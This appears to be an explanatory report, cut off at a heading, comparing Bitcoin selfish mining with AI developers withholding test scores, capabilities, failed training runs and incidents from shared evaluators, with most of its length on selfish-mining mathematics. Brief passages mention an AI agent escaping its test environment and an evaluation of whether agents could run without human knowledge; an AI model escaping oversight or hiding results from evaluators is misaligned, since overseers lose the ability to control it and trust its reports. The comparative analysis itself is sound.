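# Does Bitcoin's selfish-mining threshold limit when AI developers gain by withholding results from a shared evaluator?

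## What is being compared, and what would it mean for the threshold to apply?

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. A worldwide network of computers keeps its records, and operators known as miners compete to add new entries and collect a reward for each. Miners are supposed to publish each entry as soon as they finish it. In selfish mining, a miner tries to earn more than its proportional share of new bitcoins by keeping finished entries private and releasing them when this makes rivals' work worthless. Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that this strategy pays off once the miner's share of the network's computing power passes a threshold, which is at most one third.

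Developers of large AI systems also withhold information, including poor test scores, unreleased abilities, failed experiments and accidents. Several now submit their work to the same outside evaluators. If a miner's size determines whether it gains from secrecy, perhaps a developer's size does too, and perhaps at a similar threshold. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how Bitcoin works and a clear account of what a developer could withhold and from whom.

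### Blocks, mining and the longest chain

Unlike coins and notes, digital money has the problem that an owner can try to spend the same unit twice. In *Bitcoin*, the white paper that introduced the currency, the pseudonymous Nakamoto proposed solving this with a single public list of transactions, with an order everyone accepts and no trusted party in charge. Miners gather new transactions into batches called blocks. Each block refers to the one before it, forming a chain called the blockchain.

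A valid block must contain the solution to a puzzle. The miner puts an arbitrary number into the block and runs the block through a hash function, whose output can't be predicted without computing it. If the output falls below a set value, the miner has found a block. If not, it changes the number and tries again. A solution takes an enormous number of attempts to find but only one calculation to check. Because miners can only search by trial and error, a miner's chance of finding the next block is proportional to its mining share, written α, which is its fraction of the network's total computing power. With α = 0.1, it finds one block in ten on average. The finder collects newly created bitcoins, 3.125 per block since April 2024, plus the fees that users attach to their transactions.

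About every two weeks, the software makes a difficulty adjustment, resetting the puzzle so that blocks join the main chain at an average of one every ten minutes. If miners add machines, they produce more blocks only until an adjustment makes the puzzle harder. Over time, miners compete for shares of a nearly fixed total of about 144 blocks a day.

Blocks take time to travel across the network, so two miners sometimes find competing blocks before either has heard of the other's. The chain then forks into two branches. Under Nakamoto's longest-chain rule, miners build on the longest chain they know. (Strictly, it is the chain that took the most computing work, which is usually the same one.) When two branches are equally long, each miner works on whichever block reached it first and keeps the other in reserve. The next block makes one branch longer, and everyone moves to it. A block on the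 losing branch is called a stale block, and it earns its finder nothing even though it is valid and the finder used electricity to produce it.

Accidental forks have become uncommon. Eyal and Sirer put the rate at about one per 60 blocks. In the discussion under *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, a post on a Bitcoin developer forum, one contributor counted 22 stale blocks among roughly 39,000. After allowing for stale blocks that monitors miss, the contributor estimated a rate of about one in 1,300.

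b10c (2026), in *Two block reorg at height 941880*, documented a longer fork than usual. On March 23, 2026, the mining group AntPool published block number 941,881, and less than two minutes later another group, ViaBTC, added number 941,882 on top of it. A third group, Foundry, had found its own blocks for the same two positions, but almost nobody else was building on them. Some three minutes later Foundry found number 941,883. Its branch now had three blocks against two, the rest of the network switched over, and the AntPool and ViaBTC blocks became stale. At the price of around $71,000 per bitcoin that ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, gave in its account of the event, each lost block was worth about $220,000 before fees.

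Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether Foundry had hidden its blocks on purpose. Zawy12 noted that Foundry's first block became visible only after its rivals' second, and called the episode selfish mining in effect, whatever the intention. b10c, who runs computers that monitor the network, thought Foundry had not hidden them deliberately. Bitcoin software does not pass on a block that merely ties with one it already has, and b10c reproduced the observed pattern on a test network of four machines without any secrecy. The test shows that normal software behavior could explain the pattern, but it does not rule out deliberate withholding. Specialists with time-stamped logs from many machines could not settle the question outright, even though Bitcoin's blocks eventually become public.

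### Why miners form pools, and what selfish mining adds

AntPool, ViaBTC and Foundry are mining pools. A miner with one millionth of the network's computing power would, at one block every ten minutes, wait about 19 years for a block on average, and could easily wait much longer. In a pool, many miners work together and divide each reward according to the work that each has contributed. As Eyal and Sirer explain, joining a pool leaves a miner's expected income unchanged but makes it far steadier. (A member can also cheat its own pool by concealing full solutions from it. This is pool block withholding, a different practice from selfish mining.)

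Pools matter here because they combine many small miners into a few large actors. Zawy12 put Foundry's share at 33% at the time of the March fork, which is close enough to one third to make the threshold a practical concern.

Nakamoto was concerned with a different threshold. The white paper's security argument requires honest miners to control more computing power than any group of attackers, because a group with more than half could outrun everyone else and rewrite past payments. Nakamoto added that even such a group ought to find it more profitable to follow the rules. Most people assumed that a minority could not earn more than its proportional share by breaking them. Eyal and Sirer rejected this assumption. Their selfish miner builds a private branch and reveals blocks at chosen moments, so that honest miners work on blocks that will go stale. This requires neither a majority nor rewriting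 payments. Both sides waste effort, but above the threshold the honest miners waste proportionally more, so the selfish miner ends up with a larger share of the main chain than its share of computing power.

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, traces the weakness to Nakamoto's implicit assumption that all miners have the same view of the blockchain. The comparison with AI arises because a developer also knows things about its own models that its rivals and evaluators do not, and can choose when, or whether, to tell them.

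### The shared verification pool

The AI counterpart to Bitcoin's public chain is an evaluator, leaderboard or reporting scheme to which several developers submit models, results or incidents, and whose findings they all rely on. For this comparison, the report calls it a shared verification pool. Its members remain competitors and share only the source of judgment, unlike members of a mining pool, who combine their computing power and split the income.

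The most familiar shared evaluator is the public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, anyone can type in a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers from different models. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. LMArena, the organization behind it, described the site as shared infrastructure for testing models before and after release, and said that only publicly released models receive a rank. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site became the standard comparison for the industry, the press and academic researchers, which is why developers care about their rank.

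Outside evaluators work more privately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. None had the right to approve the final industry-wide report, but any of them could have left silently before approving the release of its information, and all could redact non-public details about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so one company's good result did not automatically hurt another, as it would on a leaderboard. A government institute that tests models from several developers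 is the same kind of evaluator, though the law may give it powers that METR had to negotiate.

In an incident-reporting scheme, developers send a common body accounts of things that went wrong, rather than models, and the body passes on warnings or publishes patterns. Suppose one company's AI agent escapes the closed environment where engineers are testing it. Reporting the escape would somewhat embarrass that company but could help the others avoid the same accident. The scheme is useful to each member only to the extent that the others report.

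### Four things a developer can withhold

The simplest thing to hide is an evaluation score, the result of a particular test on a particular version of a model. A developer can test many versions and publish only the best result, a practice called selective disclosure. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models. They argue that such testing favored a handful of companies. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena agrees that private testing happens but rejects the charge of favoritism, arguing that any developer may submit as many public and private versions as the site has capacity for.

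A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has measured it. Developers can withhold capabilities without suppressing any scores, for example by keeping a stronger model for internal use and submitting a weaker one. A leaderboard of released models cannot reveal this, but METR's access to internal models could. Some rules require the tested model to match the released one. Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, requires a developer that receives a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The site removes the model if the public cannot use it within two weeks. This policy does not cover models that developers never submit.

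Failed training runs are a different case. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, and a failed run may show one developer that a line of research doesn't work while others may still be pursuing it. If the developer stays silent, its rivals may spend months and a great deal of computing power learning the same thing. Their situation seems similar to that of honest miners working on a branch that is about to go stale, but the comparison needs to be checked carefully.

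Incidents, finally, are events in which a system caused harm or came close to it. A developer that conceals one protects its reputation and perhaps its legal position. Concealment hurts people who might otherwise have taken precautions, including the developer's competitors and their users. Incidents also differ from one another far more than Bitcoin blocks do. Block rewards are fungible, meaning interchangeable, whereas a minor fault and a near-catastrophe each count as one incident.

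### Three readings of the question

To ask whether the threshold "applies" to these cases can mean at least three things, and some notation, introduced here only for illustration, keeps them apart. Let *s* be a developer's size as a fraction of the whole shared verification pool. Let *G(s)* be what a developer of that size gains by withholding a result instead of reporting it at once, while the other developers report honestly. A positive *G* means that withholding pays. The readings are:

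- (a) Below one third, withholding never pays: *G(s)* ≤ 0 whenever *s* < 1/3.
- (b) Above one third, withholding pays: *G(s)* > 0 whenever *s* > 1/3.
- (c) Some threshold in a developer's size exists, at another value: there is a size *s\**, different from 1/3, below which withholding does not pay and above which it does.

If (a) held, an evaluator could safely trust its smaller members and concentrate on any that approached a third. If (b) held, the evaluator should expect every member above that size to withhold whenever possible. Under (c), the evaluator would still sort members by size, but would first need to find the right threshold.

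Different evidence would refute each reading. One small developer that gains by hiding a bad score would refute (a), and one very large developer that loses by hiding it would refute (b). Reading (c) is harder to refute, since a critic has to show that size does not determine who gains. That would be so if developers of every size gained, if none did, or if something else decided it, such as the chance of being found out. Some readings can also be true while others are false. If the threshold were one fifth, for example, (b) and (c) would be true and (a) false. Similarly, Bitcoin's threshold can be lower than one third, which is its highest possible value.

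All three readings also assume that *s* has a definite meaning. In mining it is a share of computing power, because computing power finds blocks. For an AI developer it could be a share of several things, which give different figures. By Singh and colleagues' estimate, Google had received 19.2% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, so neither was near a third by that measure. In METR's exercise, each of the four companies made up a quarter of the membership. Shares of computing power, users or revenue would give other figures again. A claim about developers "above one third" must therefore name the quantity, and the quantity must be relevant to what the developer gains from silence. Each reading needs a separate test for scores, capabilities, failed training runs and incidents, since a company large enough to profit from hiding one of these may still lose by hiding another.

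## How does withholding blocks pay, and where does one third come from?

A selfish miner that keeps a block private risks losing a reward it would almost certainly have collected by publishing at once. Whether withholding is more profitable than publishing depends on the miner's share of the network's mining power and on how quickly its blocks reach other miners. Without Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, withholding could never earn a miner anything extra.

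### The strategy, case by case

Eyal and Sirer call their strategy Selfish-Mine. In their model, one selfish miner (or a pool that acts as one) has mining share α, and all the other miners follow the rules. The selfish miner bases its decisions on its lead, which is how many blocks longer its private branch is than the public chain.

When the selfish miner has no private blocks, it works at the end of the public chain like everyone else. If the others find the next block, it accepts that block and starts again. If it finds the block itself, it withholds it, which gives it a lead of one, and tries to add a second block on top.

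A lead of one is the only position in which the selfish miner can lose anything. If the others find the next block, they have caught up, and the selfish miner immediately publishes its hidden block. The network now sees two branches of equal length. The selfish miner works on its own branch, and so does a fraction γ of the honest miners, those whom its block reached first. The remaining honest miners work on the competing block. The next block breaks the tie:

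- If the selfish miner finds it, its branch wins and it collects two rewards.
- If an honest miner finds it on top of the selfish miner's block, each side collects one reward.
- If an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block, the honest side collects two rewards and the selfish miner's block goes stale.

Suppose instead that the selfish miner finds another block while it is one block ahead. Its two hidden blocks are now safe. As soon as the others find a block and cut its lead to one, it publishes both. Everyone moves to its longer branch, and the honest block goes stale.

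With a lead of three or more blocks, the selfish miner can safely wait. Each time the others find a block, it publishes its oldest hidden block and keeps mining in private. Its longer branch will eventually replace the honest miners' new blocks. Since the selfish miner has less than half of the computing power, the others eventually reduce its lead to two, and when they find the next block, it publishes all its remaining hidden blocks. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018) note in *On profitability of selfish mining* that the miner would collect the same rewards if it ignored the honest blocks until its lead fell to two.

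The computer scientist Ed Felten described the selfish miner's advantage as one of information in *Bitcoin isn't so broken after all*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The selfish miner has less computing power than its opponents, but only it knows how long the hidden branch is. It can therefore choose when to end the race between the two branches, which the honest miners do not know is happening.

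### How often each case arises

Eyal and Sirer treat the process as a state machine to find out whether the gains outweigh the losses. A state machine is a list of possible situations with a probability for each move between them. Every new block causes one move. The selfish miner finds that block with probability α and the others with probability 1 − α. State 0 means there are no private blocks, state 0′ is the tie, and the other numbers give the selfish miner's lead.

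| State | If the selfish miner finds the next block | If the others find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead becomes 1 | State stays at 0; others earn 1 |
| 1 | Lead becomes 2 | Tie (0′) |
| 0′ | Back to 0; selfish miner earns 2 | Back to 0; each side earns 1 (probability γ(1 − α)), or others earn 2 (probability (1 − γ)(1 − α)) |
| 2 | Lead becomes 3 | Back to 0; selfish miner earns 2 |
| 3 or more | Lead grows by 1 | Lead shrinks by 1; selfish miner earns 1 |

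Let p₀, p₀′, p₁, p₂ and so on be the fractions of the time, measured in blocks found, that the system spends in each state. Over a long period, the system must enter every state as often as it leaves it. A lead of one arises only when the selfish miner finds a block in state 0, and a tie arises only when the others find a block against a lead of one. The system must also climb from each lead to the next as often as it comes back down. These conditions give

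p₁ = αp₀

p₀′ = (1 − α)p₁

pₖ₊₁ = [α/(1 − α)] pₖ, for every lead k of 1 or more.

With α below one half, each longer lead is less common than the one before it. The fractions must add up to one, which fixes the remaining unknown:

p₁ = α(1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α² + 2α³).

The average income for each block that anyone finds then follows from the table. The selfish miner's income is

r(selfish) = 2αp₀′ + γ(1 − α)p₀′ + 2(1 − α)p₂ + (1 − α)(p₃ + p₄ + …),

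and the income of all the others together is

r(others) = γ(1 − α)p₀′ + 2(1 − γ)(1 − α)p₀′ + (1 − α)p₀.

(The 2013 preprint contains misprints at this point. It gives the wrong probability for honest miners extending their own block in a tie, and it adds a stray term to the others' income. The version that appeared in 2018 has the correct probability, and neither slip affects the final result.)

The two incomes add up to less than one, because some blocks go stale. The selfish miner's share of the main chain, R, is its income divided by the total. After substituting the state probabilities, Eyal and Sirer obtain

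R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, who criticized much of the original analysis, reached the same formula by another method. They treated block discoveries as random events in time and calculated how long each round of the attack lasts and how much it earns.

### From the formula to the threshold

Withholding raises the miner's share of the main chain when R is greater than α. Multiplying out that inequality and collecting terms gives

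α(1 − α)²[4α + γ(1 − 2α)] > α(1 − α)²(1 + α).

The common factor cancels and leaves 4α + γ(1 − 2α) > 1 + α, or

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

The right-hand side is the profitability threshold. If no honest miner builds on the selfish miner's block in a tie (γ = 0), the threshold is 1/3. If half of them do, it is 1/4. If all of them do, it is zero, so a miner of any size gains by withholding. Even a lead of one block then carries no risk, because the hidden block always ends up on the main chain.

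One third is the share of mining power at which the selfish miner and the honest miners waste the same proportion of their work. With α = 1/3 and γ = 0, each side loses 4 of every 17 blocks it finds, about 23.5%. A smaller selfish miner loses more ties and builds fewer long leads, so it wastes a larger proportion of its blocks than the honest miners do of theirs, while a larger one wastes a smaller proportion.

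To check the algebra, Eyal and Sirer simulated 1,000 miners of equal power, of whom 1000α followed Selfish-Mine and the rest followed the ordinary rules. The program picked the finder of each block at random instead of solving puzzles, and it treated the travel time of blocks as negligible. Whenever two branches tied, it assigned exactly a fraction γ of the honest miners to the selfish branch. The results matched the formula. Because the simulation shares the formula's assumptions, the match confirms the calculation but is little evidence of how miners or networks behave in practice.

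*Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* later relaxed one of these assumptions by simulating blocks with a realistic travel time. With γ set to zero, withholding began to pay at a share between 36% and 37%, slightly above the theoretical 33.33%.

### A miner with 40%, and one with 30%

The table below applies the formulas to two miners, both with γ = 0.

| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
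|---|---|---|
| No private blocks (p₀) | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Lead of one (p₁) | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Tie (p₀′) | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Lead of two (p₂) | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Lead of three or more | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| Selfish miner's income per block found | 0.215 | 0.341 |
| Others' income per block found | 0.573 | 0.364 |
| Selfish miner's blocks that go stale | 28.2% | 14.8% |
| Others' blocks that go stale | 18.2% | 39.3% |
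| Selfish miner's share of the main chain | 27.3% | 48.4% |

The 40% miner's income of 0.341 has three parts. Winning ties brings in 2 × 0.4 × 0.098, or 0.079. Releasing two blocks from a lead of two brings in 2 × 0.6 × 0.109, or 0.131. Longer leads bring in 0.6 × 0.219, another 0.131. The other miners earn 0.6 × 0.410, or 0.246, when there is no private branch, and 2 × 0.6 × 0.098, or 0.118, when they win ties. Together they all earn 0.705, and the remaining 0.295 is the fraction of all blocks that go stale.

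Of that 0.295, the selfish miner loses 0.059 and the others lose 0.236. The selfish miner therefore ends up with 0.341/0.705, or 48.4%, of the main chain, with 40% of the computing power. But because the total is smaller, the miner earns less for now. It gets 0.341 rewards per discovery, compared with 0.4 if it published every block at once. At the normal rate of 144 discoveries a day, that is 49.1 rewards instead of 57.6.

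The simulation in *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* shows this initial loss clearly because it leaves out the difficulty adjustment. In one run of 100 simulated days, a selfish miner with 40% of the computing power won 4,595 of the 9,806 blocks on the main chain, or 46.9%. An honest miner of the same size could have expected about 5,760 blocks in that time.

With 30% of the computing power, the miner loses by both measures. It rarely builds a long lead, and more than a quarter of its blocks go stale, so even its share of the main chain falls below 30%, and waiting does not help.

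### Why the profit waits for the difficulty adjustment

Until the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty, a miner's machines find blocks at a fixed average rate, whatever the miner does with them. Withholding can lose the miner some of those blocks but can't produce more. The miner's costs are the same either way, because the machines always run at full capacity. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved from this that without difficulty adjustments no strategy earns more per unit of time than honest mining, and they conclude that selfish mining is an attack on the difficulty adjustment.

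The adjustment comes after every 2,016 blocks on the main chain. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) explains that it makes the puzzle easier in proportion to any delay. The software counts only main-chain blocks, so it responds to a delay in the same way whether the network has lost machines or its miners are producing many stale blocks.

Decentralized Thoughts (2020), a blog on distributed computing, gives an example in which miners find a block every 10 minutes but 20% of the blocks go stale, so the main chain grows by one block every 12.5 minutes. The next difficulty adjustment restores the intended rate of one block every 10 minutes, which means that miners now find a block every 8 minutes. The total number of rewards per day is then back to normal, so a miner with a larger share of them earns more.

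The effect is stronger for the miner with 40%. The main chain slows to one block every 14.2 minutes, so the first 2,016 blocks take nearly 20 days. Over that period, the miner earns about 169 fewer rewards than it would have by mining honestly. The puzzle then becomes easier by a factor of 1.42, and the miner's income rises to 69.7 rewards a day, 12.1 more than from honest mining. It recovers its loss in another 14 days and is ahead from about day 34. The honest miners never recover their losses, because their 60% of the computing power now earns 74.3 rewards a day, down from 86.4. The miner with 30% would earn 39.3 rewards a day after the adjustment, still less than the 43.2 it would earn by mining honestly.

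Grunspan and Pérez-Marco give a general formula for the wait. If δ is the factor by which the attack lengthens the first adjustment period, the miner breaks even after

R(δ − 1) / (R − α)

periods of 14 days. The denominator is small just above the threshold, so the wait there is long. With γ = 0, a miner with a 35% share would need nearly 15 weeks. A miner with 10% of the computing power and γ = 0.9, also only just above its threshold, would need about 10 weeks.

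Negy, Rizun and Sirer, in *Selfish Mining Re-Examined*, dispute that the attack must last this long. They argue that the lower difficulty makes up for the initial shortfall even if the miner stops withholding. In their example, a miner with a 10% share mines selfishly for one adjustment period and honestly for the next. It wins 205 blocks in the first 15.29 days and 202 in the following 12.82 days, an average of 14.47 a day, compared with 14.40 for honest mining throughout. The gain is tiny but arrives within a month, while the 10-week figure is correct for a miner that keeps withholding. With γ = 0, alternating in this way pays only above a share of about 37%, so it is a weaker long-run strategy than continuous selfish mining.

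The initial loss may have discouraged miners from trying selfish mining. *The mathematics of Bitcoin* (2020) suggests that the loss partly explains why nobody had observed the attack in Bitcoin. In *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, Doger and Ulukus (2025) consider the obstacle smaller than many people believed, because continuous selfish mining becomes profitable in under eight weeks for a wide range of values of α and γ. A miner still has to finance the loss and trust that its share of mining power, its connections and the price of bitcoin will hold up until it profits.

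If the profit comes from the difficulty adjustment, changing the adjustment should remove it. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose that miners report stale blocks and that the software count them when it adjusts the difficulty. The difficulty would then stay the same, and withholding would never pay. Doger and Ulukus doubt that this would work in the long run, because honest miners who are losing money can leave the network, which lowers the difficulty anyway.

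### What one third does and does not guarantee

The threshold falls as γ rises, so it is highest at γ = 0, where it equals one third. In the model, a miner with between one third and one half of the computing power gains by withholding, however badly connected it is, as long as it keeps withholding past the difficulty adjustment.

Eyal and Sirer write that such a miner profits even if it loses every block race, meaning the race to reach other miners first. In their formula, a miner with γ = 0 still wins a tie whenever it finds the next block itself. These wins provide nearly a quarter of the 40% miner's income. Without them, its share of the main chain would be about 37%, and withholding would not pay.

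A share below one third doesn't guarantee that selfish mining is unprofitable. The miner with 30% loses at γ = 0, but it breaks even if a quarter of the honest miners build on its block in a tie. With γ = 1/2 its share of the main chain is 32.7%, and with γ = 1 it is 38.1%. Even a miner with 10% can profit if γ exceeds 0.875. Later researchers also found strategies other than Selfish-Mine that are profitable at somewhat lower shares. Soon after the preprint appeared, Miller wrote in *Why the Cornell paper on Bitcoin mining is important* that the case for shares above one third was self-contained and easy to verify, but that nobody had proved honest mining was the most profitable choice for anyone smaller.

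Of the three readings set out earlier, Bitcoin mining fits (b), that withholding pays above one third. It fits (a), that withholding never pays below one third, only if γ is zero and no better strategy exists. One third was never a guaranteed safe size for miners, so Bitcoin gives no grounds for treating it as one for AI developers.

### Would other miners join?

Eyal and Sirer also claimed that a selfish pool above the threshold would attract new members until it controlled the currency. With γ = 0, a selfish pool with 40% of the computing power earns 1.21 times its proportional share, and one with 45% earns 1.45 times. Miners outside the 40% pool earn 0.86 times their share, so a small miner could raise its income by about 40% by joining. Existing members would welcome new miners because their own income per machine rises as the pool grows. Once the pool had a majority, it could ignore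 everyone else's blocks and take all the rewards.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco found a gap in this argument and filled it. Eyal and Sirer had shown that above the threshold, the pool's total income rises faster than its size. But members divide that income, so they care whether income per unit of computing power rises, which is a stricter condition. The formula implies that it does. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco still did not accept the conclusion, because miners can prefer a selfish pool only if they know it is selfish, and by then the rest of the network would probably know too and take countermeasures. The influential Bitcoin developer Gavin Andresen said he would urge members to leave any large pool that tried the strategy, according to Hacking Distributed's *Response to feedback on selfish mining* (2013), Eyal and Sirer's reply to their critics.

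Felten objected that a member could work for the selfish pool while it was ahead and mine honestly whenever it was not. Every block that this "fair-weather" miner found would end up on the winning chain, so it would earn more than members who stayed. Felten argued that every member would be tempted to do the same and the pool would fall apart. Hacking Distributed's *Response to Fairweather Mining* (2013) replied that pools pay members for partial solutions, which prove how much work each has done, and that a member who leaves for part of the time loses pay for that part. In the comments under the original post, Felten answered that such a member could mine for itself while away and still earn more overall. Another commenter, Nicholas Weaver, pointed out that the outcome depends on how the pool hands out work. Under one common method, members can't see which block they are building on, so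 they can't tell when to switch.

The exchange did lead Eyal and Sirer to narrow their claim to say that selfish mining beats honest mining when everyone else is honest. They had not shown that it is the best strategy regardless of what others do, or analyzed what happens when several pools withhold at once. Miller observed that whether a coalition would form was a separate question. The threshold does not depend on whether one forms, because a single company that already owned more than a third of the computing power would not need to recruit anyone.

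### Random tie-breaking

The threshold depends on γ, so Eyal and Sirer looked for a way to control γ. Under Bitcoin's rules, miners build on whichever block reached them first, which gives an advantage to anyone who can spread blocks quickly. A selfish miner could set up many computers that only pass on messages. As soon as one of them detected an honest block, all of them would spread the selfish miner's block instead. With enough of them, the miner could push γ toward one and the threshold toward zero. In the preprint, Eyal and Sirer treated this as the actual condition of Bitcoin in 2013. In the published version, they are more cautious and argue that the rules don't guarantee a low γ.

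"Majority Is Not Enough" proposes that a miner who learns of two equally long branches pass on both and choose at random which one to build on. On average, half of the honest miners would then build on each branch, however well connected the selfish miner was. This would fix γ at 1/2 and the threshold at 1/4. Miners could adopt the change gradually, since each one that did would reduce the selfish miner's influence a little.

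Although the remedy protects against a very well-connected attacker, it can help a poorly connected one, as Gordon Mohr pointed out in a comment on Miller's post. If γ would otherwise be close to zero, for instance because pools have learned to defend themselves, choosing at random raises it to 1/2 and lowers the threshold from one third to one quarter. Even at its best, the remedy would not have made Bitcoin safe when Eyal and Sirer proposed it, since some pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power and occasionally more than a third.

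## How firm is the threshold in Bitcoin and similar currencies?

Eyal and Sirer's threshold of one third assumes one strategy, one selfish miner and one rule for choosing between branches. Changing any of these changes the threshold. In *SoK*, Finkbeiner, Najd and colleagues survey the many models that followed and find that conclusions about selfish mining often hold only under a particular model's assumptions.

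### Better strategies than Selfish-Mine

Eyal and Sirer compared Selfish-Mine only with honest mining. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) looked for the best strategy against honest miners. After each new block, the selfish miner in their model can give up its private branch, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish just enough to create a tie, or wait. The best choice depends mainly on how many blocks each side has found since the branches split.

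Standard methods for such problems maximize a sum, but the miner wants to maximize a share, which is a ratio of two sums. Sapirshtein and colleagues get around this by guessing the share, ρ. Each of the miner's blocks on the main chain then scores 1 − ρ, and each of the other miners' blocks there scores −ρ. The guess was too low if the best strategy's average score is positive, and too high if it is negative. They repeat the calculation with better guesses to get closer to the true share. A computer can't handle branches of unlimited length, so they cut the branches off at 75 or 95 blocks and calculate how much difference the cut could make.

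The best strategy is more persistent than Selfish-Mine, which gives up as soon as the public chain is ahead. With about a third of the computing power and γ = 0, a miner with one block should keep trying to catch up when the public chain has two blocks, and give up only when that chain has three. If the miner has four blocks, it should keep trying even when it is two behind.

Persistence adds little income. At a share of exactly one third, where Selfish-Mine breaks even, the best strategy yields 33.7% of the main chain. At 47.5%, it yields 80.2%, compared with 78.3% for Selfish-Mine. No strategy can yield more than α/(1 − α) for a miner with share α, because each of its blocks can displace at most one honest block.

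The threshold therefore falls only slightly, but for years nobody had proved exactly where it lay. In 2016, Kiayias and colleagues proved that nobody gains by breaking the rules if every miner has at most 30.8% of the computing power, and that honest mining stops being stable above 45.5%. They did not settle the range in between. Their model was also simpler than Bitcoin, since everyone learned of each discovery immediately, miners had fewer possible moves, and all honest miners built on the honest block in a tie. Because miners had fewer moves, the upper figure could lie well above one third.

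Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026), in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, allow the selfish miner many more moves and distinguish two kinds of tie. In one, the honest miners catch up with the selfish miner, which can respond with a block it has already prepared. In the other, the selfish miner catches up with the honest miners. The fraction of honest miners who join the selfish miner's branch may differ between the two kinds. For each combination of fractions, Sakurai and colleagues calculate a share of mining power below which no strategy earns more than honest mining, and another above which a specific strategy does. Across a million combinations, these two shares never differ by more than 0.00003 of a percentage point. Their formulas give the following thresholds, shown beside those for Selfish-Mine.

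| Honest miners who join the selfish branch | Selfish-Mine | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None, in either kind of tie | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| Half when the honest side catches up, none when the selfish miner does | 25% | 25% |
| Half in both kinds of tie | 25% | 23.2% |

The last row describes the random tie-breaking that Eyal and Sirer proposed as a remedy. Sapirshtein and colleagues had already computed the same 23.2%, and they explain why it is lower than the 25% that Eyal and Sirer expected. Under Bitcoin's existing rule, a miner that catches up from behind gains no support, because the honest block has already reached everyone. If miners choose between tied branches at random, half of them mine on the latecomer's branch. The remedy therefore gives a miner more reason to keep working on a branch that has fallen behind.

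### What delay does to the threshold

These calculations assume that a published block reaches everyone before anyone finds the next one. Sapirshtein and colleagues argue that without this assumption the threshold vanishes, and that a miner of any size can gain by departing from the rules in some way.

The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on the long accidental forks that delays occasionally cause. In such a fork, a miner that has followed the rules may have k − 1 blocks on one branch against k on the other. Under the rules, it must switch to the longer branch and lose all k − 1 blocks. It could instead try to find the next two blocks before the others find one. The chance of success, q, doesn't depend on k, but the number of blocks at stake grows with k, so the attempt is worth making in a long enough fork.

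But the gain can be extremely small. If delays are short, q is about α², and the attempt is profitable once k + 1 exceeds 1/α. By this rough calculation, a miner with 10% of the computing power would have to wait for an accidental fork in which it had nine blocks against ten. Such a fork requires a long series of nearly simultaneous discoveries, and even a single stale block occurs only about once per 1,300 blocks in Bitcoin. The result rules out a proof that small miners never gain, but it gives them no practical reason to cheat.

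Delay affects ordinary selfish mining in both directions. It can make the selfish miner's releases arrive too late, and realistic travel times raised the threshold in the forum simulation described earlier. It also wastes honest miners' work, which helps the selfish miner. Sakurai and colleagues give a correction for this second effect. If a fraction s of everyone else's blocks go stale by accident, a threshold of α\* becomes

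(1 − s)α\* / (1 − sα\*).

With one stale block in 1,300, the threshold for γ = 0 falls from 32.94% to 32.92%. In a currency where 10% of blocks went stale, it would be 30.7%.

### Several selfish miners at once

The number of selfish miners matters far more than the choice of strategy. Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues (2026), in *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios*, simulated up to seven miners that each followed Selfish-Mine without cooperating. They ran 100,000 rounds of block-finding five times for each setting, with γ = 1/2. When the selfish miners were equally large, withholding began to pay at these shares:

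| Selfish miners | Threshold for each | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 42% |
| 3 | 19% | 57% |
| 5 | 14% | 70% |
| 7 | 11% | 77% |

Earlier simulations by other researchers gave the same results for up to three miners, and figures one percentage point higher for five and seven.

When several miners hide branches, one miner's release can trigger another's. Suppose Alice has two hidden blocks and Bob has three. When an honest miner finds a block, Alice publishes her branch to overtake it. Bob now sees a public chain only one block shorter than his own, so he publishes too, and both Alice's blocks and the honest block go stale. A small selfish miner can therefore lose heavily to a large one. In earlier work that Perešíni and colleagues review, a miner facing a selfish rival with at least 40% of the computing power did much worse if it was the smaller of the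 two.

A miner whose share is too small to profit from withholding alone can thus profit once others withhold too. The function *G(s)* introduced earlier for AI developers assumes that everyone else reports honestly. In mining, dropping that assumption can cut the threshold by more than half, so a figure that is accurate for a lone developer could be wrong for an evaluator whose other members also hide results.

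Perešíni and colleagues ran the same tests on two alternative designs. Strongchain counts near-miss puzzle solutions toward the weight of a branch, and its threshold was 46% for one selfish miner and 32% each for two. Fruitchain, which stores transactions in smaller, easier-to-find units inside the blocks, had a threshold of 38% for either one or two selfish miners. Both designs change what a blockchain contains, whereas a more recent proposal changes only how miners respond to a rival branch.

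### Inertial mining

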